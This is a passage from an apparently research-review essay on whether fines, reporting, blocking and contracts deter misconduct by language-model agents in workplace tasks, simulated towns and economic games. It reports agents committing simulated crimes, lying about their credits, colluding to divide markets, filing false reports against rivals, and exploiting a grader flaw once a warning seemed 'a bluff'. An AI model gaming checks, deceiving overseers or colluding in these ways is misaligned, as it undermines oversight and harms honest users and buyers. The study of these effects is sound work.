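| As optional | 15% | 34% | 56% | 73% |

Becker's model predicts the rise from the small fine to the large one, but not that a small fine would do worse than none. Okamoto and colleagues compare this result to the Haifa day-care centres, where a fine turned lateness into something parents could buy. If "unlikely" means a 20% chance, the small fine has an expected cost of $480, far less than the $2,400 saved by breaking the rule.

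But when the rule was optional, the same small fine more than doubled compliance. Perhaps a fine makes an optional rule look more serious and a strict one less serious. Some of the change may also come from other differences in wording, because adding a fine changed the optional and neutral instructions in several ways. The strict version is the cleanest test because its statement of the rule stayed the same. Three models accounted for most of the average drop in compliance with the strict version. Gemini 3 Flash's compliance fell from 100% to 34% with the small fine and returned to 100% with the largest, while five of the twelve models complied every time.

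The fine's size and likelihood rose together, so these results don't show which of them mattered. The word "unlikely" alone might have caused the drop. Another test suggests that the likelihood of being fined matters, at least when the agent hears of a recent case. With the small fine and neutral wording, Grok 4.1 Fast complied 8% of the time, compared with 92% when a colleague mentioned that another office had just been caught and fined. Gemini 3 Flash's compliance rose from 12% to 80%. But that office had paid $4,800, twice the fine in the instructions, so the message also raised the apparent severity.

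### Threats, checks and other influences

Two larger studies of what leads models to cross set limits found no consistent effect from threats or the prospect of being checked.

Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Language Models Cross the Line?*, asked seven models to fill in records, such as tax forms, from fixed facts. They compared falsification with and without each of two messages, in 35 combinations of model and scenario:

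| Message | Falsification rose | No change | Falsification fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| A threat of consequences | 6 | 25 | 4 |
| A notice that the record may be checked | 5 | 23 | 7 |

Falsification was already rare in this set-up, so there was little for these messages to deter. Qi and colleagues also class the threat as a form of pressure, which changes what is at stake in the task, so it isn't the same as a penalty for lying.

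Other changes had much clearer effects. The average falsification rate rose from 1.2% to 24.8% when the instructions included an internal reporting rule that conflicted with the facts. In a different task, models used a risky tool more often when the approved tool had failed permanently than when it had failed temporarily, in 18 of 21 combinations. An operator might therefore prevent more violations by fixing its instructions and keeping approved tools working than by adding a threat.

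For *Propensity Inference* (2026), Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute collected more than 600,000 responses from 23 models. They varied twelve features of eleven workplace scenarios in which a model could misbehave, for example by suppressing a message it was supposed to pass on. The features with the largest effects on whether it did were its instructions and conflicts between its goal and people's wishes. It made little difference whether the scenario implied that a human would review the model's actions, or whether the misconduct would achieve anything.

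An agent that weighed consequences should care about both. The researchers caution, though, that their cues about success were subtler than those about conflict, which often ran to several paragraphs. Review in these scenarios also carried no stated penalty, so the results bear only indirectly on deterrence.

### The same payoffs in different words

In Becker's model, two descriptions of the same penalty should have the same effect. *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics* (Chen, Hansen and Lu) proposes checking for this kind of stability before companies deploy an agent.

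Language models can make different choices when the same outcomes are worded as losses instead of gains. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (Jeremy M., 2026) described risky choices in terms of either what would be saved or what would be lost. All six models chose the safe option less often under the loss wording, by between 27 and 79 percentage points. The gap narrowed when models first read more about the options, although a change in the prompt's format may explain part of that. The wording of a penalty could matter in the same way on a platform that uses deposits. "You keep 70 of your 100" and "you lose 30 of your 100" describe the same penalty, but an agent might take more risks after reading the second.

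The wider setting may matter too. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) tested five models on choices with equal expected value and found that framing comes from the details of the scenario as well as from the language of gain and loss.

The name of a penalty can also affect compliance. With the medium fine, Gemini 3 Flash complied 64% of the time when Okamoto and colleagues called it a "fine" and 28% when they called it a "charge". They suggest that commercial words make a penalty look like a price. But the model complied 60% of the time with "surcharge", which is just as commercial, and each figure comes from about 25 attempts, so the pattern may not be reliable.

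Stating payoffs as numbers can also change behaviour. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) tested fourteen models on realistic versions of games in which each side gains by acting selfishly but both can end up worse off. Adding numerical payoffs made the models choose the self-interested outcome 7.7 points more often and the best outcome for everyone 10.6 points less often. This may help explain why a small fine reduced compliance in the purchasing test, since it gave the models another number to weigh against the savings.

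Some models have the opposite problem and barely respond to payoffs. Chen and colleagues describe GPT-4o's choices in trust and bargaining games as "strikingly insensitive to payoff structure". Training it on a few hundred examples of self-interested play shifted its choices towards maximising its own payoff, so a fine might work better on the retrained model. But in a simulated market with no fine, the retrained model settled on monopoly prices.

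## Experiments in simulated agent societies

In simulated societies, several agents share a world for days and can help, harm or report one another. This lets researchers study how a penalty depends on other parties, which a test with one agent leaves out. Victims or witnesses have to report the violation, bystanders may learn from the violator's punishment, and the violator can take revenge on whoever reported it.

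### Emergence World, a town without enforcement

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated town of ten agents built by the company Emergence AI. Each agent has a profession, a memory and more than 120 tools for talking, publishing, voting on laws and other activities. Agents can also punch, intimidate or rob one another, or set fire to buildings. Their instructions classify violence, theft and arson as crimes, but also list punching and intimidation as ways to gain Influence, which every agent needs. The town has a police station, but in the first experiments complaints filed there had no effect.

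The researchers ran the town with different models under the same rules. When all ten agents were Claude Sonnet 4.6, none punched anyone, stole anything or burned anything in 15 days. When all ten were Grok 4.1 Fast, they began retaliating against one another within hours, and all were dead within four days. Angelo (2026), in *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society. Claude was the safest*, reports about 180 crimes by the Grok agents. But the crimes may not have caused the deaths. Hyland-Wood and colleagues, who studied the logs, think the agents died because they ran out of energy. Crimes and deaths are therefore separate measures of harm in the town.

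### CoordX World, a town with penalties

In November 2026, Hyland-Wood and colleagues rebuilt the town as CoordX World to see what happens when someone enforces its laws. Emergence AI had not published the engine, so they worked from its prompts, character profiles and logs, and the original town might have behaved differently. Their version has ten agents and 39 tools, and each run lasts two or three simulated days. They deliberately chose a hard case by using the non-reasoning version of Grok 4.20 for every agent.

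The study had four main conditions. With no enforcement, crimes had no official consequences. With witness proof, a victim or witness could report a crime, and the report succeeded about as often as police in New South Wales, Australia, solve crimes of that type: 49% of the time for intimidation, 30% for punching, 21% for theft and 6.5% for arson. A successful report brought an immediate penalty. With certain proof, every action left a digitally signed entry in a shared record, so every true report succeeded. With blocking, the system refused any attempt to use the four crime tools. In each condition, the agents' instructions described the rules truthfully.

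Two of the three authors designed the protocol behind the shared record, and all three designed the rule system that does the blocking, so they have an interest in both working well. To limit how much this could affect their findings, they registered their hypotheses before each study, reported every run and published their data.

Study 1 was mostly about blocking, but it also showed that a record has little effect unless something uses it. Three runs with every action signed but no enforcement had 26 crimes in total, compared with 37 in three unsigned runs. The authors don't consider this difference meaningful.

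For Study 2 the researchers gave the agents more reason to offend. Each punch or intimidation earned 80 points of Influence, which determined how much an agent was paid for working. They ran each condition five times for three simulated days. One agent, Anchor, committed most of the crimes, so the table counts it separately:

| Study 2 | No enforcement | Witness proof | Certain proof | Blocking |
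|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crimes | 191 | 267 | 260 | 0 |
| Crimes by Anchor | 152 | 249 | 251 | 0 |
| Crimes by the other nine agents | 39 | 18 | 9 | 0 |
| Reports | 3 | 43 | 11 | 0 |
| Proven reports | 0 | 17 | 11 | 0 |

Both conditions with penalties had more crime than the condition with none. This doesn't show that penalties increased crime, because runs under identical rules varied widely. The five runs with certain proof had 123, 89, 13, 33 and 2 crimes. Punishment was also very rare. Agents could report crimes only at the police station, and few went there, so they reported 16% of crimes in the condition with witness proof and 4% in the condition with certain proof.

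Study 3 let agents file reports from anywhere. It compared only the two kinds of proof, with five runs of two simulated days each:

| Study 3 | Witness proof | Certain proof |
|---|---|---|
| Crimes | 154 | 118 |
| Crimes by Anchor | 126 | 107 |
| Crimes by the other nine agents | 28 | 11 |
| Reports | 50 | 39 |
| Proven reports | 21 (42%) | 36 (92%) |

The three reports that failed despite certain proof didn't match any crime. The run with certain proof had fewer crimes in four of the five pairs. If certain proof had no effect, a result at least this favourable would occur by chance about 19% of the time, so this is weak evidence that certain proof reduced crime.

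Study 3 also had no runs without enforcement, so it can't show whether either system was better than having none. A rough comparison with Study 2 isn't encouraging. The unenforced town in Study 2 had 12.7 crimes per simulated day, while the towns in Study 3 had 15.4 with witness proof and 11.8 with certain proof.

### The punished agent and the other nine

Anchor's profile, which comes from Emergence World, instructs it to "manufacture productive conflict" by means that include "physical confrontations". In Study 3, Anchor committed 86% of the crimes and received 54 of the 57 penalties. The penalised agent committed another crime after 49 of the penalties, and the median gap was one simulated hour, or one turn. Seven of the other eight penalties came in the last two hours of a run. Hyland-Wood and colleagues write that Anchor, in its reasoning, treated being reported as more conflict rather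 than as a drawback.

The penalties didn't stop Anchor, but they might have slowed it down a little. Anchor averaged about one crime every two hours, and agents tend to report it when it is active, so one would expect a short gap between a penalty and its next crime if the penalty had little or no effect. The witness-proof runs offer a better test because chance decided which true reports succeeded. Comparing Anchor's behaviour after successful and unsuccessful reports would show what the penalty changed.

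The other nine agents committed 28 crimes with witness proof and 11 with certain proof, a fall of 61%. Hyland-Wood and colleagues credit the whole reduction in Study 3 to these agents. But Anchor committed 19 fewer crimes with certain proof, just over half of the total fall of 36. That was only a 15% fall for Anchor, and it could easily be chance given how much the runs varied.

Criminologists call a penalty's effect on the person punished "specific deterrence" and its effect on everyone else "general deterrence". CoordX World provides some evidence of general deterrence and almost none of specific deterrence. The nine agents in Study 3 received only three penalties in total, so their own punishments can't explain much of the difference.

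The agents may have learned from Anchor's penalties or simply responded to their instructions. With certain proof, the instructions said that "a reported crime is always proven", but with witness proof they said only that it "may be proven". The results of Study 2 make the instructions seem more important. With certain proof, there were only 11 penalties in 15 simulated days, yet the nine agents committed 9 crimes, compared with 39 without enforcement. The proof and its announcement always changed together, so the studies can't separate their effects. The paper suggests testing this by pairing certain proof with the vaguer wording.

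The evidence on witness proof is less consistent. Under witness proof, the nine agents committed 1.2 crimes a day in Study 2 and 2.8 in Study 3, compared with 2.6 without enforcement. With so few crimes, one unusually aggressive agent in one run could change these results.

Anchor's profile doesn't make every model violent. The Anchor in Emergence World's all-Claude town had the same profile but threw no punches and committed no theft or arson. *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt* (Vedanta and Kumaraguru, 2026) found that in simulated governments, how a system distributed authority affected corruption more than the choice of model did, except among models that failed almost every time.

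Hyland-Wood and colleagues conclude that deterrence may depend more on the goals in an agent's instructions than on what happens to the agent. If so, penalising whoever writes the instructions might work better. Study 3 had no operator to penalise, so Anchor's instructions stayed the same however many penalties it received.

### Crime still paid

The penalties in CoordX World were too small, or too rare, to make crime unprofitable. In Hyland-Wood and colleagues' analysis of intimidation, the offender gained 80 from each act and lost 210 if a report was proven. Agents reported about a third of crimes, so when proof was certain, the expected penalty was 0.33 × 210, or about 69, leaving an average net gain of 11. With witness proof, only 48.6% of reports of intimidation would succeed, which lowers the expected penalty to about 34 and raises the net gain to 46.

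Dividing the number of proven reports by the number of crimes gives slightly lower penalties for Study 3, and much lower ones for Study 2:

| | Crimes that led to a penalty | Expected penalty | Expected net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2, witness proof | 6% | 13 | 67 |
| Study 2, certain proof | 4% | 9 | 71 |
| Study 3, witness proof | 14% | 29 | 51 |
| Study 3, certain proof | 31% | 64 | 16 |

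These figures treat every crime as an intimidation, which most were. An agent that cared only about Influence would have kept offending in all four conditions. The studies therefore never tested a penalty that made crime unprofitable, so Anchor's continued offending is not evidence that agents ignore such penalties.

A small change would have made crime unprofitable. If every reported crime had been proven, it would have been enough for agents to report more than 38% of crimes, or for the penalty to exceed about 262 at the existing reporting rate. The researchers could also have penalised every crime automatically, which would have raised the expected penalty to 210, well above the gain from crime. The shared record contained all 118 crimes and the blocking system could already recognise them, but crimes were penalised only if an agent reported them.

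Six other runs in Study 2 suggest that Anchor might have continued anyway. In these runs the researchers switched off the effects of Influence, so punching and intimidating no longer raised an agent's pay. The agents still committed 199 crimes. Three of the runs had less crime than matching runs where Influence had its usual effects, and three had more. If Anchor was seeking conflict for its own sake, as its profile instructed, then a fine in Influence would have taken away something it barely cared about. But runs varied so much that six comparisons could reveal only a very large effect.

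### Attacks on agents that report crimes

Reporting a crime can put the reporter at risk. In Study 2, offenders committed 28 crimes against agents that had reported them with witness proof and 33 against agents that had reported them with certain proof, but 25 of those 33 occurred in a single run. The corresponding counts in Study 3 were 15 and 17. Hyland-Wood and colleagues interpret these crimes as retribution.

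Some of the attacks on reporters were probably retaliation, since Grok agents in the original town often answered one attack with another. For example, when Flora stole credits from Anchor, Anchor immediately threatened to put a bounty on Flora. But Anchor attacked other agents constantly, and it would have attacked some of the reporters even if they hadn't reported it. Measuring retaliation would require comparing how often an offender attacked the same agent before and after that agent reported it.

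If the retaliation was real, it should be subtracted from the harm that penalties prevent. Suppose every two proven reports deter two crimes but provoke one against a reporter. Reporting then prevents only half as much harm as it seems to. Agents that expect to be targeted may also stop reporting, which would make punishment less certain. Automatic detection would avoid the problem because there would be no reporter to retaliate against.

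### Blocking crimes instead of punishing them

Blocking reduced crimes to zero in all eight runs of Studies 1 and 2. This follows from the design, because an agent can't punch anyone if the system rejects the command. Agents still made 124 attempts, 109 of them by Anchor, so blocking didn't change what Anchor was trying to do.

The system can also allow crimes up to a quota and block the rest. In Study 1 the researchers based the quotas on Australian crime rates, multiplied by 1, 10, 30 or 100, and no run exceeded its limits. But in one of these twelve runs, the agents used up their quota for intimidation and then moved on to punching. This displacement was probably malign, since intimidation was the mildest of the four crimes. A rule that covers only the most common violation may therefore push agents towards a worse one.

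Even under a complete ban on the crime tools, agents could still insult or mislead one another with permitted messages. Hyland-Wood and colleagues didn't measure how often they did. In Emergence World, the agents in the Claude town didn't punch anyone, steal or commit arson. Akkil and colleagues still found, by checking agents' claims against the town's accounts, 18 confirmed cases in which Claude agents lied about how few credits they had when asking for more. That was more than in any other town.

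A town can also fail for reasons unrelated to crime. One of the three blocked towns in Study 1 lost seven of its ten agents because they ran out of energy. The researchers then changed the energy rules, and none of the blocked towns in Study 2 collapsed.

The crime tools were easy to ban because the town didn't need them. Many real actions are harmful only in some circumstances. An exchange can't ban all price messages, for example, and a filter for false prices will sometimes block honest trades. Hyland-Wood and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure how much honest agents lose under blocking. They recommend blocking actions that must never happen and penalising actions that a system can't refuse in advance. They note that in another group's simulated market, a mediator that guaranteed trades also did better than sanctions.

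### When the enforcer cheats

The first three studies relied on a single honest system to check actions and judge reports. In Study 4, Hyland-Wood and colleagues divided the agents among three organisations and tested what happened when one of them cheated. In some runs, Anchor's organisation hosted the platform and kept the only log. In others, each organisation kept its own copy of a shared record, and an action took effect only if both other organisations accepted it.

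The cheating followed a script written by the researchers. Anchor's organisation let its own agents' crimes through, erased them from its log, and filed false reports against agents of the other two. The system otherwise blocked crimes and penalised any that got through. Each set-up ran five times:

| Study 4 | Crimes | False reports upheld |
|---|---|---|
| Central host, honest | 0 | none filed |
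| Central host, cheating | 71 | 55 of 55 |
| Shared record, everyone honest | 0 | none filed |
| Shared record, one organisation cheating | 0 | 0 of 55 |

Anchor committed all 71 crimes, 39 of them against agents of its own organisation. Agents filed 42 complaints, but the cheating host upheld none and instead penalised innocent agents 55 times. At 210 points per penalty, they lost 11,550 points, while Anchor received no penalties. Anyone who judged the system by the penalties it collected would have wrongly thought it was actively enforcing the rules.

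The shared record defeated this script by design, because the two honest organisations rejected Anchor's crimes and found no evidence for the false reports. But the script didn't include every way to cheat. For example, if every other organisation has to approve an action, a dishonest one could presumably block its competitors' legitimate actions.

The agents of the other two organisations kept complaining even though the host ignored them. They filed 3 complaints on the first day and 24 on the second, while the crimes against them rose from 11 to 21. The researchers had expected them to give up on the host, but two days may be too little time for them to lose confidence in it. In these runs, the agents didn't correct the failure themselves. None of them proposed to expel a member of the cheating organisation, although the town's rules allowed it.

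### One hundred agents and an empty threat

Google DeepMind observed a similar failure in September 2026, in an experiment that was not designed to study cheating. Clark's *Import AI 472* and The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describe the experiment. The researchers asked 100 agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro to prove 71 mathematical conjectures. Agents could post on a public board, message one another privately and study a shared library, to which the system automatically added every proof that passed its grader. Their instructions warned that any attempt to get around the grader "will be detected" and would earn "zero credit".

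After about an hour, the agents had solved 37 of the problems. One agent then discovered a flaw in the grader, and the system added its false proof to the library as valid. Other agents found such proofs while looking for useful techniques, and later also spread the method in private messages. Within 27 minutes, they had used the flaw to get the remaining 34 problems marked as solved. The Next Web reports that the behaviour recurred in independent runs.

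Nine per cent of the agents cheated readily, 5% refused at first and then cheated, 24% refused and protested, and 62% never noticed. Of the 38 agents that did notice, 24 refused, although cheating was easy and nobody punished it.

The agents that changed their minds had learned that the threat was empty. One wrote that the warning "now appears to be a bluff" after it saw others cheat without consequences. The agents seem to have revised their estimate of how likely punishment was much as human offenders do, by noticing what happens to others. Competition also pushed them towards cheating. Each problem closed permanently once any agent had submitted an accepted solution, so an honest agent could spend an hour on a proof and lose the problem to an agent that submitted a false one.

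Even if enforced, a penalty of zero credit would have been weak, because it leaves a caught agent no worse off than before it cheated. Suppose a solution earns one credit, and an agent has a 5% chance of finding an honest proof in the time it has. If the grader catches a fraction p of false proofs, cheating earns 1 − p on average, which is more than the 0.05 from honest work unless the grader catches at least 95%. If the rules also deducted one credit for each false proof caught, cheating would earn 1 − 2p, and honest work would earn more once the grader caught more than 47.5%.

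The protesting agents tried to stop the cheating by warning others in private and in public, refusing to continue working, filing bug reports and suggesting repairs to the grader. But nobody monitored the complaints channel during the run. Clark explains that the agents also had no way to challenge a false proof, remove it from the library or punish the agent responsible.

One of the agents asked the organisers to strip the cheats of their credit and reopen the problems. Stripping the credit would have changed only the cheats' payoffs. Reopening the problems would have reduced the harm by giving honest agents another chance, provided someone also removed the false proofs so that nobody copied or relied on them. Neither step would have recovered the computing time honest agents had already wasted.

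The DeepMind researchers propose giving such groups ways to resolve disputes and apply graduated sanctions, which start small and grow with repeated violations. They see the protests as a sign that agents could help govern themselves. But agents may be reluctant to write the necessary penalties into their own rules. *Internal vs. External* (2026) compared rules that groups of agents agreed on with rules that an outside optimiser produced for them. The optimiser's rules included instructions to spend an agent's own tokens on punishing free riders, while the groups were reluctant to sanction their own members.

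## Experiments with penalties in agent markets and public-goods games

The rules of an economic game fix every payoff, so anyone can calculate what a violator gains, what a penalty takes from the violator and what everyone else loses. The harm from a punch in a simulated town is harder to measure. Researchers have tested penalties on language models in several economic games, with conflicting results.

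### How restricting output harms buyers

In a Cournot market, firms choose how much to produce, and the price then depends on the total. Suppose two firms sell two goods, A and B, and the price of each good is 100 minus half the quantity of that good on sale. Firm 1 makes A for 40 a unit and B for 50, and firm 2's costs are the reverse. If the firms compete, each chooses the quantities that earn it the most given the other's output. If they divide the market, each makes only the good that costs it less to produce.

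| Per round | Output of each good | Price | Profit per firm | Buyers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 73 | 63.3 | 1,444 | 2,689 |
| Market division | 60 | 70.0 | 1,800 | 1,800 |

Buyers gain the difference between what they would have been willing to pay and what they pay. Market division reduces this gain by 889 a round. Of this, 800 goes to the firms through higher prices, and the other 89 is lost because buyers make fewer purchases.

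### Fining agents that divide a market

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (*Institutional AI*, 2026) ran this market with GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in three same-model pairs and three mixed pairs. In the ungoverned condition, the agents only had to maximise profit. In the prompt-only condition, their instructions also prohibited collusion, market division and restricting output. In the enforced condition, a program monitored the market and penalised suspicious patterns, first with a warning, then with fines of 35%, 75% and finally 100% of a round's profit. Persistent offenders could also be suspended for several rounds.

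These fines were large enough to outweigh the gain from dividing the market. Division earns each firm an extra 356 a round, while the lowest fine, 35% of a profit of 1,800, is 630. That fine makes division unprofitable if it applies in more than 56% of rounds, and a 100% fine does so if it applies in more than 20%.

The researchers scored each run from 0 to 4 for collusion, using two measures. One was concentration, the sum of the firms' squared market shares, which is 0.5 when two firms split a good equally and 1 when one firm sells all of it. The other was how unevenly each firm divided its output between the goods. They compared both with the competitive level. Each condition had 90 runs:

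| | Ungoverned | Prompt only | Enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44% | 6% |
| Concentration above the competitive level | 49% | 42% | 18% |
| Firms' total profit per run | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

Enforcement lowered the average score for all six pairs. The written ban made little difference overall, and pairs of GPT-5 Mini agents scored higher with it (3.60) than without it (2.93).

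The fines may not explain all of the improvement. Agents in the enforced condition also received a notice every round that gave their current status and advised them to "diversify across commodities". The prompt-only agents had a fixed list of prohibitions and no such feedback. A condition with the same notices but no fines would show how much of the effect came from the fines. The threat of penalties alone rarely prevented all misbehaviour, since 81 of the 90 enforced runs had at least one warning, fine or suspension.

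### Collusion scores and buyers' losses

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues measured signs of collusion and did not report what buyers lost. The two can come apart in either direction.

Suppose each firm makes 30 units of each good. Total output of each good is then 60 and the price is 70, as under market division, so buyers still lose 889 a round. Each firm earns 1,500, more than it would earn by competing. Yet the published collusion score would be 0, because the firms have equal shares and neither specialises. The program also checked whether firms' quantities stayed unusually similar, so it might still have caught this scheme.

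The score can also overstate harm. In the 2024 experiment that this one copied, agents often settled on about 80 units of one good and 5 of the other. If each firm does this with a different good, the score is 4, the most severe. But total output of each good is then 85 and the price is 57.5, so buyers pay less than under competition.

The fall in profits is not conclusive, because fines account for some of it. Enforced runs averaged 4.7 fines. If each fine took between 35% and 100% of a competitive round's profit, they would total 2,400 to 6,900, or roughly a fifth to a half of the 13,014 drop.

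Suspending one firm could even hurt buyers, because the other would then have a monopoly on both goods. Given its limit of 100 units a round, the remaining firm would earn the most by charging 72.5 for its cheaper good and 77.5 for the other. The buyers' gain would then be 1,263, compared with 1,800 when the firms divide the market. There were only 12 suspensions, so this probably had little effect on the averages. The simulation recorded every price and quantity, so working out the buyers' losses directly would have taken little extra effort.

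### False reports against competitors

The program in that market relied only on public data, but many platforms depend on user reports, which a dishonest agent can also exploit.

*Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) simulated marketing on social media, competition between chatbots, and fishing in a shared lake. Half of the agents were "bad". Some of these had instructions to win at all costs, sometimes with encouragement to abuse the reporting system. Others came from a model that the researchers had trained on bad advice and insecure code, neither of which was related to the simulations. Under the simplest rule, any report permanently removed the agent it named.

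If 16 marketing agents compete for the votes of 64 simulated users, each gets four votes a round on average. Getting eight rivals removed doubles that average to eight. An agent loses nothing by making a false report, so an agent trying only to maximise its votes has an incentive to report every rival, honest or not.

The agents trained on bad advice and insecure code filed many false reports in the marketing and chatbot simulations without being trained to. Honest agents disappeared almost as fast as dishonest ones. In the fishing simulation, the same kind of agent mostly reported real violations. Overfishing by others reduced its own catch, so it had a selfish reason to report accurately.

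Having a small language model check each report helped, but agents still faced no penalty for false reports. If the checker wrongly upheld one false report in ten, an agent that reported the same rival in each of 15 rounds would have a 79% chance of removing it. Ye and Steinhardt also tried removing any agent whose report failed the check. This stopped persistent abusers but also removed honest agents that had made one mistake.

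Their next rule gave each agent a reputation based on v, its number of valid reports, and f, its number of false ones:

reputation = (2 + v) / (3 + v + f)

Every agent starts with a reputation of 2/3. Each report adds the reporter's reputation to the accused agent's suspicion score, and the checker investigates only when that score reaches 2/3. An agent can exploit this by mixing true reports with false ones. If it files one true report for every two false ones, its reputation never falls below 1/3, so two of its reports against the same agent are always enough to trigger a check.

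The final version makes each false report cost more than the last:

reputation = (2 + v) / (3 + v + k × (1 + 2 + … + f))

With k = 3, the same mixture of reports quickly stops working:

| Valid and false reports so far | Reputation, simple rule | Reports needed for a check | Reputation, escalating rule | Reports needed for a check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.50 | 2 | 0.23 | 3 |
| 5 and 10 | 0.39 | 2 | 0.04 | 17 |
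| 10 and 20 | 0.36 | 2 | 0.02 | 36 |

Ye and Steinhardt compared five rules in 12 combinations of simulation and type of bad agent. The escalating rule came first or second in 11 of them, but no rule was best in all 12. Removing false reporters worked much better when agents had explicit instructions to abuse the system, because those agents often gave themselves away.

The escalating rule may work less well over long periods. An honest agent that gets one report in ten wrong would have a reputation of 0.36 after 100 reports and 0.06 after 1,000, because the total penalty grows with the square of the number of mistakes. The simulations lasted only 15 rounds, too few for this to matter much. A platform could avoid the problem by letting old mistakes expire.

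The comparison also does not measure harm. It scores each rule by how many violators and how many compliant agents it removed, so removing a marketing agent that misled users for 14 rounds counts the same as removing one after its first post.

### A mediator, a court and private punishment

In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Ng and Shen (2026) compared penalties with a way of making cheating impossible. They put 18 agents running DeepSeek-V3 in a market with three goods. Each agent could make only one good, at a cost of 1 per unit, and gained 3 from each unit it consumed of the other two goods. An agent could cheat by taking a partner's goods without delivering its own.

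The market ran for 200 rounds under each of eight arrangements. In one, a neutral mediator program completed the trade if both sides agreed to use it. It was free, and neither side could cheat once they had handed the trade over. In another, a victim could take a cheat to court. Agents could also punish each other privately, paying 1 to take 3 from the target, or leave enforcement to an automatic regulator that issued warnings, fines and suspensions.

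After round 50, the researchers began adding agents programmed to cheat on every trade. The figures are the average gain of an honest agent:

| | No cheats | 4 cheats | 8 cheats | 16 cheats | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mediator | 359 | 388 | 402 | 407 | 1,556 |
| Automatic regulator | 318 | 316 | 336 | 319 | 1,288 |
| No mechanism | 318 | 310 | 298 | 283 | 1,209 |
| Court | 206 | 242 | 214 | 189 | 852 |
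| Private punishment | 189 | 175 | 161 | 160 | 685 |

The mediator's advantage over having no mechanism grew from 41 to 124 as cheats arrived, as one would expect if it protected honest agents. Private punishment left honest agents about 130 worse off in every period, including the one before any cheats had arrived, so a failure to stop cheats can't explain its poor result. Punishment uses up both the punisher's and the target's money, and honest agents may have been punishers as well as targets.

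Victims also had little incentive to use the court. Filing a complaint cost 1. A successful complaint brought 3 in compensation, for a net gain of 2, while a rejected one brought a fine of 2, for a net loss of 3. Suing was therefore profitable on average only if the victim had more than a 60% chance of winning. Ng and Shen report that agents rarely used the court.

This experiment compares ways to protect honest agents from violators who will not change. It does not test whether the penalties could deter the added cheats, because they were programmed to cheat whatever happened to them. The ranking is also uncertain, because each arrangement had only one run. In a later test, replacing the programmed cheats with language models that had simple instructions to sabotage the market raised honest agents' gains by 14%. Ng and Shen suggest that these saboteurs gave honest agents more chances to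 trade, but the increase may also reflect variation between runs.

### Contracts that turn a penalty into a promise

Contracts did slightly worse than no mechanism in Ng and Shen's market, but they did best in a broader comparison, *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). *CoopEval* tested six models in four games where each player gains by being selfish but all do better if they cooperate.

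The prisoner's dilemma is the best-known social dilemma. In one version, two players get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Each player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, so two selfish players end up with 1 each. A contract can change this by making any player who defects pay the other 2. If the other player cooperates, a player now gets 2 by cooperating and only 1 by defecting. The same is true if the other player defects, because a cooperator receives the payment of 2, while two defectors' payments cancel out and leave them with 1 each. Both players should therefore cooperate, in which case neither has to pay.

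The payment is only a transfer, but the prospect of having to pay raises the players' combined payoff from 2 to 4, which is how a fine is supposed to work.

Tewolde and colleagues put results on a scale where 0% is what players earn if all defect and 100% is what they earn if all cooperate:

| Mechanism | Average result |
|---|---|
| Contract | 80% |
| Mediator | 70% |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 59% |
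| Reputation, partner's own record | 32% |
| Reputation, also showing earlier partners' records | 23% |
| None | 7% |

Agents proposed the contracts and mediators and then voted on them, so one good proposal could help everyone. In Ng and Shen's market, by contrast, two agents had to agree on a contract for each deal. Agents rejected many contracts or let them expire, and they broke 21% of those that came due. The penalty for a breach was 6, twice the value of a unit, and trade fell to less than a quarter of what it was without a mechanism. A penalty can leave everyone poorer if it also discourages honest trades.

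Repeated play lets an agent punish a partner by refusing to cooperate next time. Reputation should allow something similar between strangers, but the models handled reputation badly and did worse when they had more information about other players' past behaviour.

### Paying to punish free riders

In a public-goods game, players decide how much to put into a shared pot. In one common version, four players have 20 tokens each, and every token in the pot returns 0.4 to each player. A contributed token therefore returns 1.6 to the group in total but leaves its contributor 0.6 worse off. If everyone contributes everything, each player ends up with 32. A free rider who keeps all 20 while the others contribute everything ends up with 44.

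Some versions let players punish each other after they see the contributions, usually by paying 1 token to remove 3 from another player. A player who contributes nothing saves 12 tokens, so the others have to spend more than 4 between them to make that unprofitable. Each token spent on punishment reduces the group's total by 4, so punishment leaves the group better off only if it raises later contributions enough. Players may prefer to let somebody else pay for it.

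*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) compares language models with people in a public-goods game. In the human experiments used as a benchmark, the average contribution in the last round was 15.2 tokens with punishment and 3.0 without it. Teo ran the same game with six sizes of Qwen 2.5, an older family of small models. For every size, punishment slightly lowered contributions in the last round, by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens.

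One reason may be that the models often punished the wrong players. For three of the six model sizes, players who contributed more received more punishment. The largest model tended to punish low contributors, but its contributions still fell from 8.0 to 7.5.

The models may also have had too little information for punishment to deter them. The contribution prompts that Teo published don't mention punishment or show how much an agent has lost to it. If agents in the punishment condition received the same prompts, the game tested whether they could infer a penalty from their earnings. The human players knew about the punishment stage before they contributed.

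Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, let seven agents choose in each round between a group that allowed rewards and punishments and one that didn't. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, often avoided the group with sanctions:

| | Chose the group with sanctions | Average contribution, of 20 | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
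| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.6% | 18.7 | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 97.5% | 13.7 | 0 |
| o1-mini (reasoning) | 28.0% | 5.4 | 0.60 |
| o1-preview (reasoning) | 47.6% | 9.2 | 0.08 |
| o3-mini, low effort (reasoning) | 42.9% | 9.3 | 0.22 |
| o3-mini, medium effort (reasoning) | 100% | 11.1 | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, high effort (reasoning) | 70.5% | 12.6 | 0.88 |
| People | 92.9% (final rounds) | 18.3 | 1.66 |

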